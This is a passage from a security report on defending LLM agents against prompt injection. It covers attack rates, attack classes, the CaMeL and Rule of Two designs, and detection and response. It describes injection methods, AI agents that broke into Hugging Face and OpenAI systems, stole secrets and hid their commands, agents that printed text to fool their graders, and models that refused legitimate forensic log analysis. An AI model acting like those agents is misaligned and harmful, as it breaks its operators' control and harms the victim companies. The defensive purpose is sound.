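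Reducing the success rate to a tenth means an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of succeeding. That helps when each attempt takes effort, such as creating a new account, but it helps less when a script can send thousands of messages to a public chat box overnight.

But real attempts are not independent, as the Opus 4.6 figures show. If each attempt against screen use had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would succeed within ten attempts 86% of the time, and within 200 almost every time. The actual success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%. Most likely, some attacks worked quickly and others kept failing however often the attacker repeated them. If a model recognises a trick, rewording it a hundred times may not help much.

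Other effects, which the formula leaves out, make repeated attempts more dangerous. An adaptive attacker learns from each failure, so later attempts are more likely to succeed. An attacker can also reuse an injection that works, perhaps against every company with the same model and similar tools. Attackers can even practise on their own copy of an application and send the victim only the injection that succeeded.

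How much attackers can learn from each attempt depends on how their instructions reach the model. An attacker typing into a chatbot sees every answer, while one who plants an injection in an email to an employee may never find out whether the assistant read it. The same model may therefore be riskier in a public chatbot than in an internal email assistant, even though the email assistant probably has access to more valuable data.

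Zero successes in 200 injection attempts is a good sign, but it can't establish that the success rate is below 1%. If each independent attempt had a 1% chance of succeeding, all 200 would still fail about 13% of the time.

### Testing one's own application

Developers can't predict from published rates how a model will behave with their own instructions, documents and tools, so they need to run their own tests. The *PIAtlas* survey is a useful guide to what to include. Damianakis and Psounis merged 20 public datasets into a collection of 444,498 attack instructions and labelled 8,663 of them. They identified six classes of attack by starting with a fixed request, such as sending meeting notes to an outside address, and asking what else an attacker could change in the text to make the model comply.

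| Class | What the attacker changes | Example | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | An extra step added to the user's task | Training to rank instructions |
| Structural spoofing | Where the text seems to come from | Text laid out like a system message or tool result | Keeping instructions and data clearly separate |
| Obfuscation | How easily a filter can read it | Encoded text or another language | Decoding text before filtering it |
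| Social engineering | The reason to comply | A claim to be the user's manager | Checking authority outside the model |
| Scenario framing | The situation | A game or fictional role | Training the model to keep its rules in any role |
| Output coercion | The form of the answer | A fixed format that leaves no room to refuse | Checking the output against what the application allows |

The survey describes the six classes as an approximation that may change. It also found that attackers usually combine methods. The typical attack in the benchmark datasets used two classes, and obfuscation appeared alone in only four of 252 cases. Common benchmarks covered some classes poorly, including ones that people favoured in LLMail-Inject, a public contest to attack a defended email assistant. A developer who runs only a standard benchmark may therefore miss the methods a determined attacker would choose.

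The classes describe how an attacker builds the text, not how it arrives. A full test needs both:

1. **List the ways in and the possible harm.** The developer writes down every place where outside text reaches the model and the worst thing each tool could do.
2. **Build a safe copy.** The copy has fake data, and its tools record each call without carrying it out.
3. **Test each class through each way in.** The developer includes combinations of classes and repeats every injection several times, because a model can respond differently to the same text.
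4. **Judge by the tool calls.** A program can check whether the agent tried to send the email or change the record, which is more reliable than asking another model whether the attack worked.
5. **Let the attacker adapt.** A person or an attacking model sees what failed and tries again, knowing which defences are in place.
6. **Measure ordinary work.** The developer checks how many legitimate tasks the application completes, both with and without an injection present.

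Suppose Example, the company from earlier sections, tests its customer-service program this way. Outside text can reach the model through the chat box, support tickets and order notes. Example writes five injections for each of the six classes and tries each one ten times through every route, making 900 runs. Nine of them, or 1%, succeed.

That average doesn't show whether the nine successes came from nine injections that each worked once in ten tries or from a single injection in a support ticket that worked nine times in ten. An attacker who found that single injection would need only one or two attempts, so Example should report results for each injection and each route as well as the average.

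### Why more attacks don't always make better training

Developers often use automated tools to find attacks, and may judge a tool by how many it finds. He et al. tested whether this is a good measure by running two such tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against two small models on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and collected 4,282.

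The researchers then trained a separate copy of each model on each tool's attacks and tested the copies with three attack methods not used in training. The table shows how many of the 40 test tasks the most successful method broke.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
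| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 6 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 |

In three of the four comparisons, the agent trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack. But only the first difference is large, and the others are only one or two tasks. For Llama, PISmith's collection was barely larger, with 1,783 attacks to RL-Hammer's 1,671. The study is good evidence that extra attacks may add nothing, but much weaker evidence that they do harm. It doesn't show that training made the agents worse than untrained ones. Simple attacks had broken all 40 tasks on the unprotected Qwen3-4B, so even the trained copy that failed on 19 was an improvement.

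He and colleagues think that once a tool found a trick that worked, such as claiming that the user's task was already finished, it tended to reuse that trick on task after task. Both tools had features meant to encourage variety, but these were based on wording, so a tool could satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

To check this, the researchers had a language model describe the strategy behind each successful attack. They then scored from 0 to 1 how well each collection's strategies explained attacks from an outside source. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 and PISmith's stopped improving early, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. PIPETTE's lead is less convincing than the other two tools' early plateaus, because only PIPETTE rewarded its attacking model using a version of this score.

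A developer can apply the same idea without special software by sorting successful attacks into the *PIAtlas* classes before counting them. If 4,000 of 5,000 attacks use a false claim that the task is finished, they count as one finding. The developer should fix that weakness and then look for attacks in the classes with few or no successes.

### Can a better model solve the problem?

David C of the National Cyber Security Centre doubts that prompt injection will ever have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. According to Damianakis and Psounis, OpenAI has also said publicly that the problem can be contained but not solved, and most of the field now agrees.

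A defence against prompt injection can be useful without being complete. Companies let employees read email even though some of them will fall for a phishing message. Models now resist most of the static attacks that worked on earlier ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol stopped all but about one in 2,000 of OpenAI's automated direct attacks. If success rates keep falling, an attack may eventually take more effort than it is worth, even though models still have no firm boundary between instructions and data.

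The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign rose from 2% to 96% when the attacker adapted, so a falling rate may partly mean that a model has learned to resist the particular attacks in the test. Nasr and colleagues point out that experiments can't prove a defence secure and can only show that serious attempts to break it failed. A database that keeps commands and data apart gives much stronger assurance, because its protection doesn't depend on whether the attacker's wording resembles anything seen before.

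A model that never followed instructions in documents could still be manipulated. One attack on Data Sentinel worked by redefining what the task meant. Similarly, a forged note stating that a customer has already qualified for a refund contains no instruction, but an agent that relies on it may still pay the refund. The SQL comparison may therefore make the problem look simpler than it is, because separating instructions from data would not ensure that the data is true.

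Both sides could agree that better models are worth having and still disagree about how much to trust them with. That depends on how much harm one successful injection could do and how many attempts an attacker gets. A 0.1% success rate may be acceptable for a chatbot that can only give a wrong answer about opening hours, but it is far too high for an agent that can publish software to thousands of customers.

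## Designing the application so that a successful injection gains little

If an agent can publish software to thousands of customers, its developer should assume that an injection will eventually succeed and limit what the agent could then do. Most such designs enforce the limits in ordinary software around the model, where clever wording has no effect.

### Assuming the attacker controls the agent

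*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes a framework for agents that help run Kubernetes clusters, for example by reading logs and restarting failed programs. The framework assumes that after a successful injection, the attacker chooses every tool the agent calls and the values (arguments) sent with each call. A protection counts only if it still works under that assumption, so the framework doesn't rely on system prompts or classifiers, though they remain useful.

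The framework has seven layers: identity, permissions, isolation of generated code, network limits, checks on tool calls, protection of secrets, and monitoring. Rules on human approval and spending apply across all seven. Every tool call must pass through a gateway, a program that can block it. The agent has no direct connection to the cluster's controls. Separate tool servers hold the credentials and never include them in their responses, so an injection can't make the model reveal them.

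The gateway checks arguments as well as tool names. Raising the number of running copies of a program from three to five is routine, but setting it to zero shuts the program down. Podala Narasimha traces an attack in which an attacker plants an instruction in a log for any agent that reads it to shut down a shop's checkout. If the agent obeys and tries to set the number of copies to zero, the gateway blocks the change. If the gateway is misconfigured, the cluster's admission control should block it.

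Nobody has measured how well this works. Podala Narasimha reports no attack success rates, delays or costs, and proposes a benchmark that would test each layer alone and all of them together. Such tests matter because the published sample admission rule covers only accounts in the agents' own section of the cluster, while the requests would come from tool servers in a different section. The accompanying text calls for rules that cover both sections, but if a company copied the sample unchanged, the last barrier in the checkout attack would not work.

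Even a correct set of rules doesn't ensure that a permitted action is wise. A hijacked agent could still restart a healthy program or write a misleading summary for the engineer on duty.

### Whose permissions the agent uses

Many applications give their agent one shared account with enough access to serve every user. An attacker who hijacks the agent in a single conversation then gets all of that access. It is safer for the agent to act with the permissions of the person it is helping. In Podala Narasimha's framework this takes three steps:

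1. The user logs in, and the application receives a token that identifies them.
2. The gateway exchanges this token for a more limited one that names both the user and the agent.
3. The tool server carries out a request only if the user and the agent are both allowed to make it.

A customer who hijacks an order assistant built this way can see only the orders they could already see on the website.

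This helps much less when an employee with broad access uses the agent on text an outsider wrote. In the Jira demonstration, the attacker used the support engineer's access through a malicious ticket. An agent handling an outsider's ticket should have only the access that the ticket requires, no matter which employee opens it.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) also recommends limiting an agent's authority to its task. It gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that notices a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse. Nobody has asked the agent to commit the company to a new contract, but a limit on payments alone would not stop it, because the agent may be allowed to pay that supplier that amount.

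### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simple test that a developer can apply before building anything. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

A new session starts with an empty context, so it contains no earlier injection. If an agent needs all three properties in one session, Meta says the agent should work only under supervision, such as a person approving its actions.

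Meta's main example is an email assistant that reads a spam message containing instructions to forward the user's inbox to a stranger. The developer could let the assistant read only messages from trusted senders. They could give it no access to real mail, which is practical only in a test environment. Or they could let it send mail only to trusted addresses, unless the user has checked the draft. Each choice stops the theft but removes a different feature.

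An agent can also swap one property for another during a session. For example, it might search the web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. The switch has to be permanent because an injection from the web may still be in the agent's context.

The rule works only if the developer recognises all three properties, and some are easy to miss. Cline's issue-sorting machine read strangers' text and could run commands but didn't hold the publishing credentials, so a developer might have missed the third property, which the shared cache supplied. In EchoLeak, the overlooked property was Copilot's ability to communicate by displaying an image. The public travel assistant in Meta's example guards against this by opening only web addresses from trusted sources, and none that the agent has put together itself.

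### Separating the planner from the reader

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. The paper describes six designs that follow this principle to different degrees.

The most restrictive design gives the model a fixed list of actions. The model reads a customer's message and picks one, such as sending a link to the latest order or pointing the customer to the password settings. It never sees the result of the action. An injection can make the model pick the wrong action but can't add a new one to the list.

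A more flexible agent writes its plan before it reads anything untrusted. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it plans to read the calendar and then email the boss. A malicious calendar entry can't add a step or a recipient, but it can still change what the email says.

The programmer Simon Willison proposed a stronger separation in 2023, using two models. The planning model can use tools but never receives untrusted text, which goes to a reading model that has no tools. Ordinary software stores the reading model's results under names such as "address 1", and the planning model refers to them by name. It can request that an email be sent to "address 1" without receiving the address itself, so nothing hidden in the address can influence it.

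When the planner has to know what the text says, the developer can restrict the reader's answer to a form that can't hold an instruction, such as a number or a yes or no. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that collects a month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate reader checks each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can cause the reader to mistake it for an invoice, but can't make the agent send other files.

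Podala Narasimha's framework also separates a planner from a reader, but more weakly. The reader sends the planner a written summary, which can carry an injection even though it is marked as quoted data. Spotlighting also marks untrusted text, and adaptive attacks usually beat it, so the framework depends heavily on the gateway.

In a public application, the user's own message may be the attack. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and tries to talk it into a large discount. The application can turn the request into a database search and then delete the customer's message before the model writes its reply, so that the argument for a discount can't affect what the model writes.

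### CaMeL

CaMeL, a system from 2025, develops the two-model design further by having the planner write a computer program. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works. With the calendar request from above, the steps would be:

1. The planning model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that reads the calendar, formats the entries and emails them to the boss.
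2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the calendar entries as a value that the planner never sees.
3. The program passes the entries to the reading model for formatting. That model has no tools, so an injection can change only its answer.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. A value calculated from others inherits their records.
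5. Before a tool runs, the interpreter checks these records against the developer's policies. A policy might forbid sending private data to anyone who isn't entitled to read it.

The last step matters most when the program takes important data from untrusted text. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives the example of an injection that changes a recipient's address. The program would still run as planned, but the interpreter would trace the address to an untrusted document and could block private data from being sent there.

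CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add a step to the program. The text may affect which branch runs, but the planner wrote every branch before any untrusted text arrived. Unlike a low attack success rate, this guarantee doesn't depend on how persuasive the injection is.

The guarantee has several gaps:

- **The user.** CaMeL trusts the user's request. A public chatbot that gives the planner each visitor's message would be trusting a possible attacker.
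- **The policies.** Somebody has to write the rules for step 5. Without them, an injection can still change the contents of a planned email or payment.
- **The choice of branch.** An attacker can supply false information that sends the program down a harmful branch.
- **The answer.** A poisoned document can still produce a misleading summary.
- **Indirect leaks.** An attacker may be able to learn a private value from whether the program stops with an error. CaMeL's own developers demonstrated a leak of this kind.

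### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

CaMeL's best-known results come from AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, chat, banking and travel applications. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent with CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No attack of the kind CaMeL is meant to prevent succeeded. With CaMeL, the models processed about 2.8 times as much text.

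The AgentDojo benchmark suits CaMeL because an agent can plan most of the benchmark's tasks in advance. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts only six of the 97 tasks as requiring a change of plan along the way. *DRIFT* (2025), which presents a rival defence, reports that CaMeL completed none of those six. The six tasks were hard for every agent, though. DRIFT completed only 17.8% of them, and an undefended agent did only slightly better.

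Li and colleagues built a benchmark of 60 tasks, each of which requires replanning and includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. CaMeL became much less useful on these tasks, as did other defences that rely on an initial plan. Li and colleagues compared nine defences and found none both safe and useful enough to recommend for real products.

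Agents that operate a computer screen are an even harder case, since they normally look at the screen before each step. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planner prepare for many possible screens in advance. Its programs grew to about 41 tool calls, compared with five for AgentDojo tasks. An attacker could exploit the prepared branches. When the researchers disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, which the program already had instructions to click, the agent went to the attacker's website.

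Peters-Gill and colleagues found that protecting each agent in a team with CaMeL doesn't protect the whole team. They asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, and planted an injection in the applicant database. The injection never reached the coordinator's planner, but the program that planner wrote pasted the summary into a request to a second agent, which sends messages. The second agent's planner treated the whole request, including the injection, as a trusted instruction and also emailed the data to an outside address.

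The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction and data. The interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instruction, and the receiving planner can't see the data.

Progent, another defence, checks each tool call against a set of rules without changing the agent, which makes it easier to add to an existing product. Its weak point is that a language model writes the rules and can update them during a task. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with a small model and tried to trick the rule-writing model into permitting a malicious call.

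| Defence | Test | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo | 84% without, 77% with | None of the kind it is meant to prevent |
| CaMeL for computer screens | 109 tasks that an undefended agent had completed | 28% at the first attempt, 57% within five | Disguised advertisement worked |
| CaMeL on each agent in a team | AgentDojo adapted for teams, five models | Lower with CaMeL, least so for the strongest models | 12.9% without, 0.2% with |
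| Multi-CaMeL | Same test | Usually slightly lower again | 0% |
| CaMeL on each agent in a team | 112 industrial maintenance tasks | 21.6 percentage points lower | Not tested |
| Multi-CaMeL | Same tasks | About 25 points lower | Not tested |
| Progent | Part of AgentDojo, one small model | 45% without, 27% with | 25.8% without, 4.2% with |

The losses were smaller with stronger models. On the maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the scores of the two strongest models by an average of 13.4 points, and multi-CaMeL lowered them by less than one point more than CaMeL did. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all these tests without any policies for step 5, so the results don't show how many legitimate tasks such policies would block.

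Most of these tests used static attacks, so the attack figures are less informative than they look. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in the team test without any defence, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger adaptive attacks might still succeed. Narisetty and colleagues' adaptive attack on Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time, but they tried only one style of attack on one weak model.

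The case for CaMeL rests more on its design than on these percentages. To defeat it, an attacker has to find a gap in the guarantee or a bug in the interpreter. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that the current interpreter can lose track of untrusted data when that data affects a value only by determining which branch of the code runs.

### Asking a person to confirm

When an agent has to act on untrusted text, developers often require the user to approve the action, as Docker did after DockerDash. However, people approve requests out of habit. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions, and Meta lists blind confirmation as one way its rule can fail.

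In Podala Narasimha's framework, the person reviewing an agent's action sees who asked for it, the exact arguments and a preview of the result. The approval covers only that call and soon expires, so a hijacked agent can't use it for something else. The reviewer also sees the agent's reasons, but these deserve little weight because a hijacked agent may have written them to sound convincing.

Asking for approval less often also helps, because a reviewer is more likely to read three requests a day than three hundred. Under the same framework, an agent in a live system can read data freely and propose changes for someone to review later. It needs approval to make a change itself, and it can't delete anything even with approval.

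Human approval also comes too late to prevent some harm. OpenAI describes an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies. A person can block a bad reply, but by then the agent has already read the private records and may be able to leak them another way.

### Handling what the model writes

Some agents write and run programs, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. For these agents, Podala Narasimha recommends a new sandbox for each session, with its own kernel or a virtual machine, no credentials and no internet access. An attacker who takes over such a sandbox finds nothing to steal except the data the agent put there for the task.

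Google's Kubernetes service offers these sandboxes ready-made, but companies using Amazon's have to install and update the isolation software themselves. The protection also has to stay on, and Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Taming OpenClaw* that users of the agent OpenClaw can switch its sandboxing off.

Even short pieces of model output can be dangerous when other software interprets them. Dehghantanha lists loosely defined arguments, and commands pasted together from text, among the weaknesses that attackers exploit. The remedies are the ones developers already use for text from strangers:

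- **Databases.** The developer fixes the query in advance, as against SQL injection, so the model can supply an order number but can't change what the query does.
- **Templates.** The model's text goes into a blank as plain text, and the software never runs it as code. Hugging Face's data-processing software lacked this protection.
- **Shells.** The application starts one particular program and passes it the model's values separately, so that a shell never interprets them as commands.
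- **Web pages.** The application displays the answer as plain text and removes images and unapproved links.

These measures keep a value from turning into a command, but they don't make the value correct. A well-formed order number may belong to another customer, so the application still has to check permissions.

### A support assistant, tool by tool

Suppose Example, the company from earlier sections, offers a public support assistant that reads tickets and can query orders. In the first version, all the assistant's tools share one powerful account. The developers list the worst thing a single call to each tool could do, then redesign the tools.

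| Tool | Worst call in the first version | Redesigned tool | Worst call that remains | What the product loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read tickets | Reads every customer's tickets, including any passwords in them | Opens only the logged-in customer's tickets | Reads that customer's old tickets | The assistant can't learn from similar cases |
| Query orders | Copies the whole order database, or deletes it if the account can write | Takes one order number and can only read | Shows the customer one of their own orders | No open-ended questions about past spending |
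| Send a reply | Sends stolen data to an attacker, or a false payment link to a customer | Replies only to the logged-in customer, in plain text with approved links | Gives the customer false information | No pictures or links to unfamiliar websites |
| Issue a refund | Pays an attacker the largest amount the system allows | Proposes a refund to the original card for an employee to approve | Proposes a refund that nobody is owed | Customers wait for their money |
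| Run code to calculate refunds | Runs an attacker's program with the application's workload identity | Replaced by an ordinary refund calculator | Calculates the wrong refund | Employees handle unusual cases |

After the redesign, no tool lets an attacker run code or use a credential. If an attacker submits a ticket that makes the model request another customer's order, the database finds no matching order, because the software adds the logged-in customer's identity to every query.

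That protection works only if Example takes the customer's identity from the login, because anyone can type somebody else's email address into a public form. People who write without logging in get only general help, which will annoy some genuine customers.

Example also has to choose which of the assistant's tool calls its employees must approve. If the assistant handles 2,000 tickets a day and makes three tool calls for each, employees would have to approve 6,000 calls a day to cover them all. If 2% of tickets lead to a refund, they would have to approve only 40 a day to cover refunds. An employee can check 40 refunds against the order records, but probably not 6,000 calls of all kinds.

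Strictly speaking, the new assistant still has all three properties in Meta's rule. It reads untrusted tickets, accesses private orders and sends replies. This is much less dangerous than before because the orders it accesses belong to the customer who receives its replies.

If Example lets third parties sell through its shop, a seller could hide an injection in an order's delivery note. When the customer asks where the parcel is, the assistant reads the note and might tell them to reply with their card number. Limits on data access don't help, because the attacker wants the assistant to deceive the customer. CaMeL wouldn't reliably prevent this either, because its guarantee doesn't cover misleading answers.

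Example could prevent it by answering order questions with fixed replies and filling in the order number and delivery date from its own database. The seller's note would never reach the model. Customers would get reliable answers to common questions but lose much of the free-form conversation that probably led Example to use a language model.

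## Detecting an entry and responding in time

Example's redesigned assistant can still mislead a customer, and its restricted cluster can still run a poisoned image that has passed every check. So Example needs to notice when an attacker has got in and act before they can use what they find.

### Signs of a poisoned image

The earliest signs of a poisoned image appear in the registry, before anyone runs it. A new tag may have no matching release in the project's source repository, or its provenance may list an unfamiliar repository or build system. Docker's reviewers saw both in the KICS case. A company can check for both whenever it copies a release into its own mirror.

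Other signs appear only when the container runs. A program that normally contacts one database may connect to an unknown address, or one that has never used the cloud may request credentials from the metadata service. Microsoft (2026) describes an intrusion into Kestra, a tool for running automated workflows. The attacker started command shells from workflows, looked for Docker and other signs of a container environment, and installed a cryptocurrency miner.

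Monitoring also has to cover DNS, the system that looks up the numerical address behind a website's name. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes a weakness the security company Check Point found in ChatGPT's sandbox for running code. The sandbox blocked web requests but allowed DNS lookups, so Check Point could hide data in the names it looked up and receive commands in the replies. A company that monitored only web traffic would have missed this communication. OpenAI fixed the weakness in February 2026.

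### Signs of an injected application

A prompt-injected application may make tool calls that don't fit the user's request. If a customer asks where a parcel is, the assistant has no reason to search for other customers' addresses. A fixed rule can catch such an obvious mismatch, and a second model can look for subtler ones. OpenAI offers such a reviewer for its coding agent. In preliminary tests on records from the Hugging Face attack, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Nobody had injected instructions into those agents from outside, so the result is only indirect evidence that the reviewer would catch an injection.

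Secrets in the application's output are another sign of intrusion. A filter can search replies for text that looks like a key or password, but an attacker can evade it by asking the model to encode the secret. The developer can get stronger evidence by planting a fake credential where no normal task would need it, because any attempt to use it very likely comes from an intruder.

Unusual retrieval can also be a sign of an attack. One support ticket may keep appearing in answers to unrelated questions, or the model's input may contain a stranger's email alongside confidential files, as in EchoLeak. Investigators can find these patterns only if the application records what it retrieved, where the text came from, and which tool calls followed. An ordinary database log shows that the application made a query, but not which sentence prompted it.

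### Why one sign is rarely enough

Cline's nightly release pipeline had suspicious cache failures between 31 January and 3 February, according to Snyk. That was nearly a week before Adnan Khan published the flaw. But caches also fail for ordinary technical reasons, and investigating every failure would take up most of a team's time.

AI workloads make this problem worse because their normal work includes installing packages and requesting metadata, both of which Sharma and Sedai traced in their 86-second theft.

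Suppose Example starts 10,000 containers a day, and each of three signs appears in 1% of harmless containers: a new tag without a matching release, a connection to a new address, and an unexpected request for cloud credentials. Alerting on just one of these signs would produce 100 false alarms a day. If the signs were independent, alerting only when all three appear together would produce 10,000 × 0.01³ = 0.01 false alarms a day, or one every 100 days.

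In practice, the signs are not independent, because a legitimate update can bring a new tag, a new address and a new permission at once. Waiting for all three also misses any attack that shows only two.

After the KICS attack, Docker said that defence depends on combining signals. Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, warns that attackers can evade rules that depend on a sequence of events more easily than rules that look for a single important outcome. Both can be right, depending on the signal. A package installation means little without other evidence, but an immediate response is warranted if someone uses a decoy key or uses a container's credential from an outside address.

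### How Hugging Face found and reconstructed its intrusion

Hugging Face already used language models to sort its security alerts, and a combination of alerts exposed the intrusion. The company's disclosure doesn't give the time of the first alert. The agents first took data from its servers early on Saturday 11 July and were still active on Monday. The company has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a person within minutes any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response.

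Investigators then had to work out what the intruding agents had done. At ten seconds per action, one person would need about 49 hours just to read the records of all 17,600. Hugging Face gave the records to AI agents, which built a timeline, listed the credentials the intruders had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours instead of days.

Hugging Face's first attempt to analyze the logs failed because commercial models refused the work. The logs contained real attack commands, and the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

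Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need it. SANS Internet Storm Center adds that the test should use real malicious files, since a harmless sample may not trigger the safeguards. A company without the hardware could arrange for a forensic firm to provide the model.

The investigators were also lucky in their evidence. Many of the records came from an outside server the agents had been using as a base, according to a Hugging Face explanation quoted by Schneier on Security. The company recovered them while stopping the attack. The agents had encrypted most of their commands, but Elastic notes that they left encryption keys behind, and GLM-5.2 helped decipher the commands. By noze's daily counts, about 28% of the recorded actions took place on 9 and 10 July, before the agents had taken anything from Hugging Face's servers. A victim with only its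 own logs would have known much less about the attack.

Using a model to read logs also creates another opening for prompt injection, because an intruder can write text that ends up in a log. OpenAI found that its agents sometimes printed text designed to fool the automated graders in their test. A model that sorts alerts should therefore have no tools for changing systems, and its output alone should not be enough to dismiss a serious alert.

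### Elastic's detection rules

Elastic compared the public accounts of the Hugging Face attack with detection rules in its own products. The table gives examples from each stage.

| Stage | What the agents did | What Elastic's rules look for |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Made a data-processing program run their code | A server program starting a shell or download tool |
| Credential theft | Collected passwords and tokens | A process searching environment variables or opening credential files |
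| Use of credentials | Explored the clusters and cloud accounts | One account reading many Kubernetes secrets quickly, or a cloud key used from a new address |
| Escalation | Gained control of host computers | A new privileged container, or one with access to the host's disk |
| Remote control | Sent commands through public websites | A new program contacting a file-sharing site, or encoding data before connecting |

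Elastic recommends keeping these rules on even for trusted AI tools, and silencing routine alerts only for the specific programs and machines that trigger them. It also lists behaviors that may reveal an AI intruder, such as repeating a command that has already worked or following a skilled exploit with a malformed command. These clues can help an investigator, but Elastic advises against blocking activity based on them alone.

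The comparison is a useful checklist, but it doesn't show that the rules would have caught the attack. Elastic worked from published descriptions and demonstrated its alert-sorting tool on mock data. It doesn't claim that its rules cover every method the agents tried.

Some of the agents' methods would have been hard to detect with such rules. In their first theft, the agents made Hugging Face's software open a file and return its contents, without starting a shell. Later, the machines they controlled collected new commands every five seconds from a dataset on Hugging Face's own platform. A rule that flags unfamiliar addresses would probably have missed that traffic, although its regular timing might have revealed it.

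### How much time a defender has

The published times make it clear that a person can't be part of every decision.

| Event | Time taken | Measured from |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials left an Azure cluster | 86 seconds | A malicious package arriving in a container |
| Zealot stole data in a controlled test | 2–3 minutes | Its first access |
| Docker began reviewing the KICS image | About 30 minutes | The upload |
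| Agents began reading 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets | 2 hours 40 minutes | An alert at OpenAI on 19 July |
| OpenAI's staff began stopping the agents | 5 hours 34 minutes | The same alert |
| Agents controlled several Hugging Face clusters | Under 13 hours | Their first command on its servers |

The Zealot figure comes from *'Zealot' Shows What AI's Capable of in Staged Cloud Attack*, daily.dev's short summary of an experiment in which the researchers planted the weaknesses themselves. The figure is still a reasonable guide to how quickly an agent can move through a badly configured cloud.

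A registry alert mainly protects users who haven't yet downloaded a malicious image. An 86-second theft could happen about 20 times in the half hour between the upload of the malicious KICS image and Docker's review, but a pipeline's risk depends on when it downloads the image. One that did so five minutes after the upload could have lost its credentials long before the review began, while one that ran every midnight could have avoided the image altogether.

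The OpenAI times come from a second incident, in which agents attacked the company's own research systems. The agents read secrets that included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. An alert early enough to prevent serious harm can therefore still achieve little if nobody has the authority, or a quick way, to stop the activity.

Unit 42 argues that companies need to contain a compromised machine within seconds. Its parent company sells products for this, but the 86-second case supports the point. Some actions have to be automatic:

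- blocking a forbidden connection or tool call
- cutting one suspicious container off from the network, or ending one agent session
- suspending the workload identity of that container
- preventing new containers from starting with the same digest

These actions affect a small part of the system, and staff can reverse them quickly. Cutting off the container isn't enough, because an attacker who has already copied a cloud token can use it elsewhere until it expires.

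A person should normally decide whether to shut down a whole cluster, replace a password that many programs share, or take a public service offline, but the decision needs a deadline. After the July incidents, OpenAI told its staff to pause an activity that had triggered a severe alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. It is also building a way to stop an evaluation automatically if nobody answers. Once the attacker has lost access, rebuilding machines and reading the full logs can wait hours.

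### The response, step by step

The order of the response is the same at both entry points, but the work differs.

| Step | Poisoned image | Injected application |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Isolate | Cut off every container running the digest and block new ones | Turn off the agent's tools and stop new outside text from reaching it |
| 2. Revoke | Cancel every credential the image could reach, including the host's if it had the Docker socket | Cancel every credential the tools could use, and any secret in text the model read |
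| 3. Purge | Remove the image from machines, mirrors and caches, with anything it installed | Remove the injected text from its source, the search index and the agent's memory |
| 4. Find what ran | List the machines that started the image and what they contacted | List the sessions that read the text and the tool calls that followed |
| 5. Notify | Tell affected users, the publisher and the registry | Tell affected users and the owners of any other system the agent reached |

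Staff should save a copy of the container and its logs before deleting anything. Otherwise, the purge can destroy evidence needed for the fourth step.

OpenAI's experience shows the danger of delaying isolation. On 26 June, agents broke into its Artifactory server, which stores software packages. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged the agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Staff linked the scan to a hacking test and let the test continue. The agents kept using Artifactory until their activity overloaded it on 4 July.

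The attacker's access was not fully revoked, so they got back into Trivy and uploaded more poisoned images. Aqua Security found that the attacker also made some of the company's internal code repositories public.

According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, its developers deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. They didn't notice because the management page they checked didn't list the exposed token and showed no active tokens. Cline now tests the old credential itself to make sure it no longer works.

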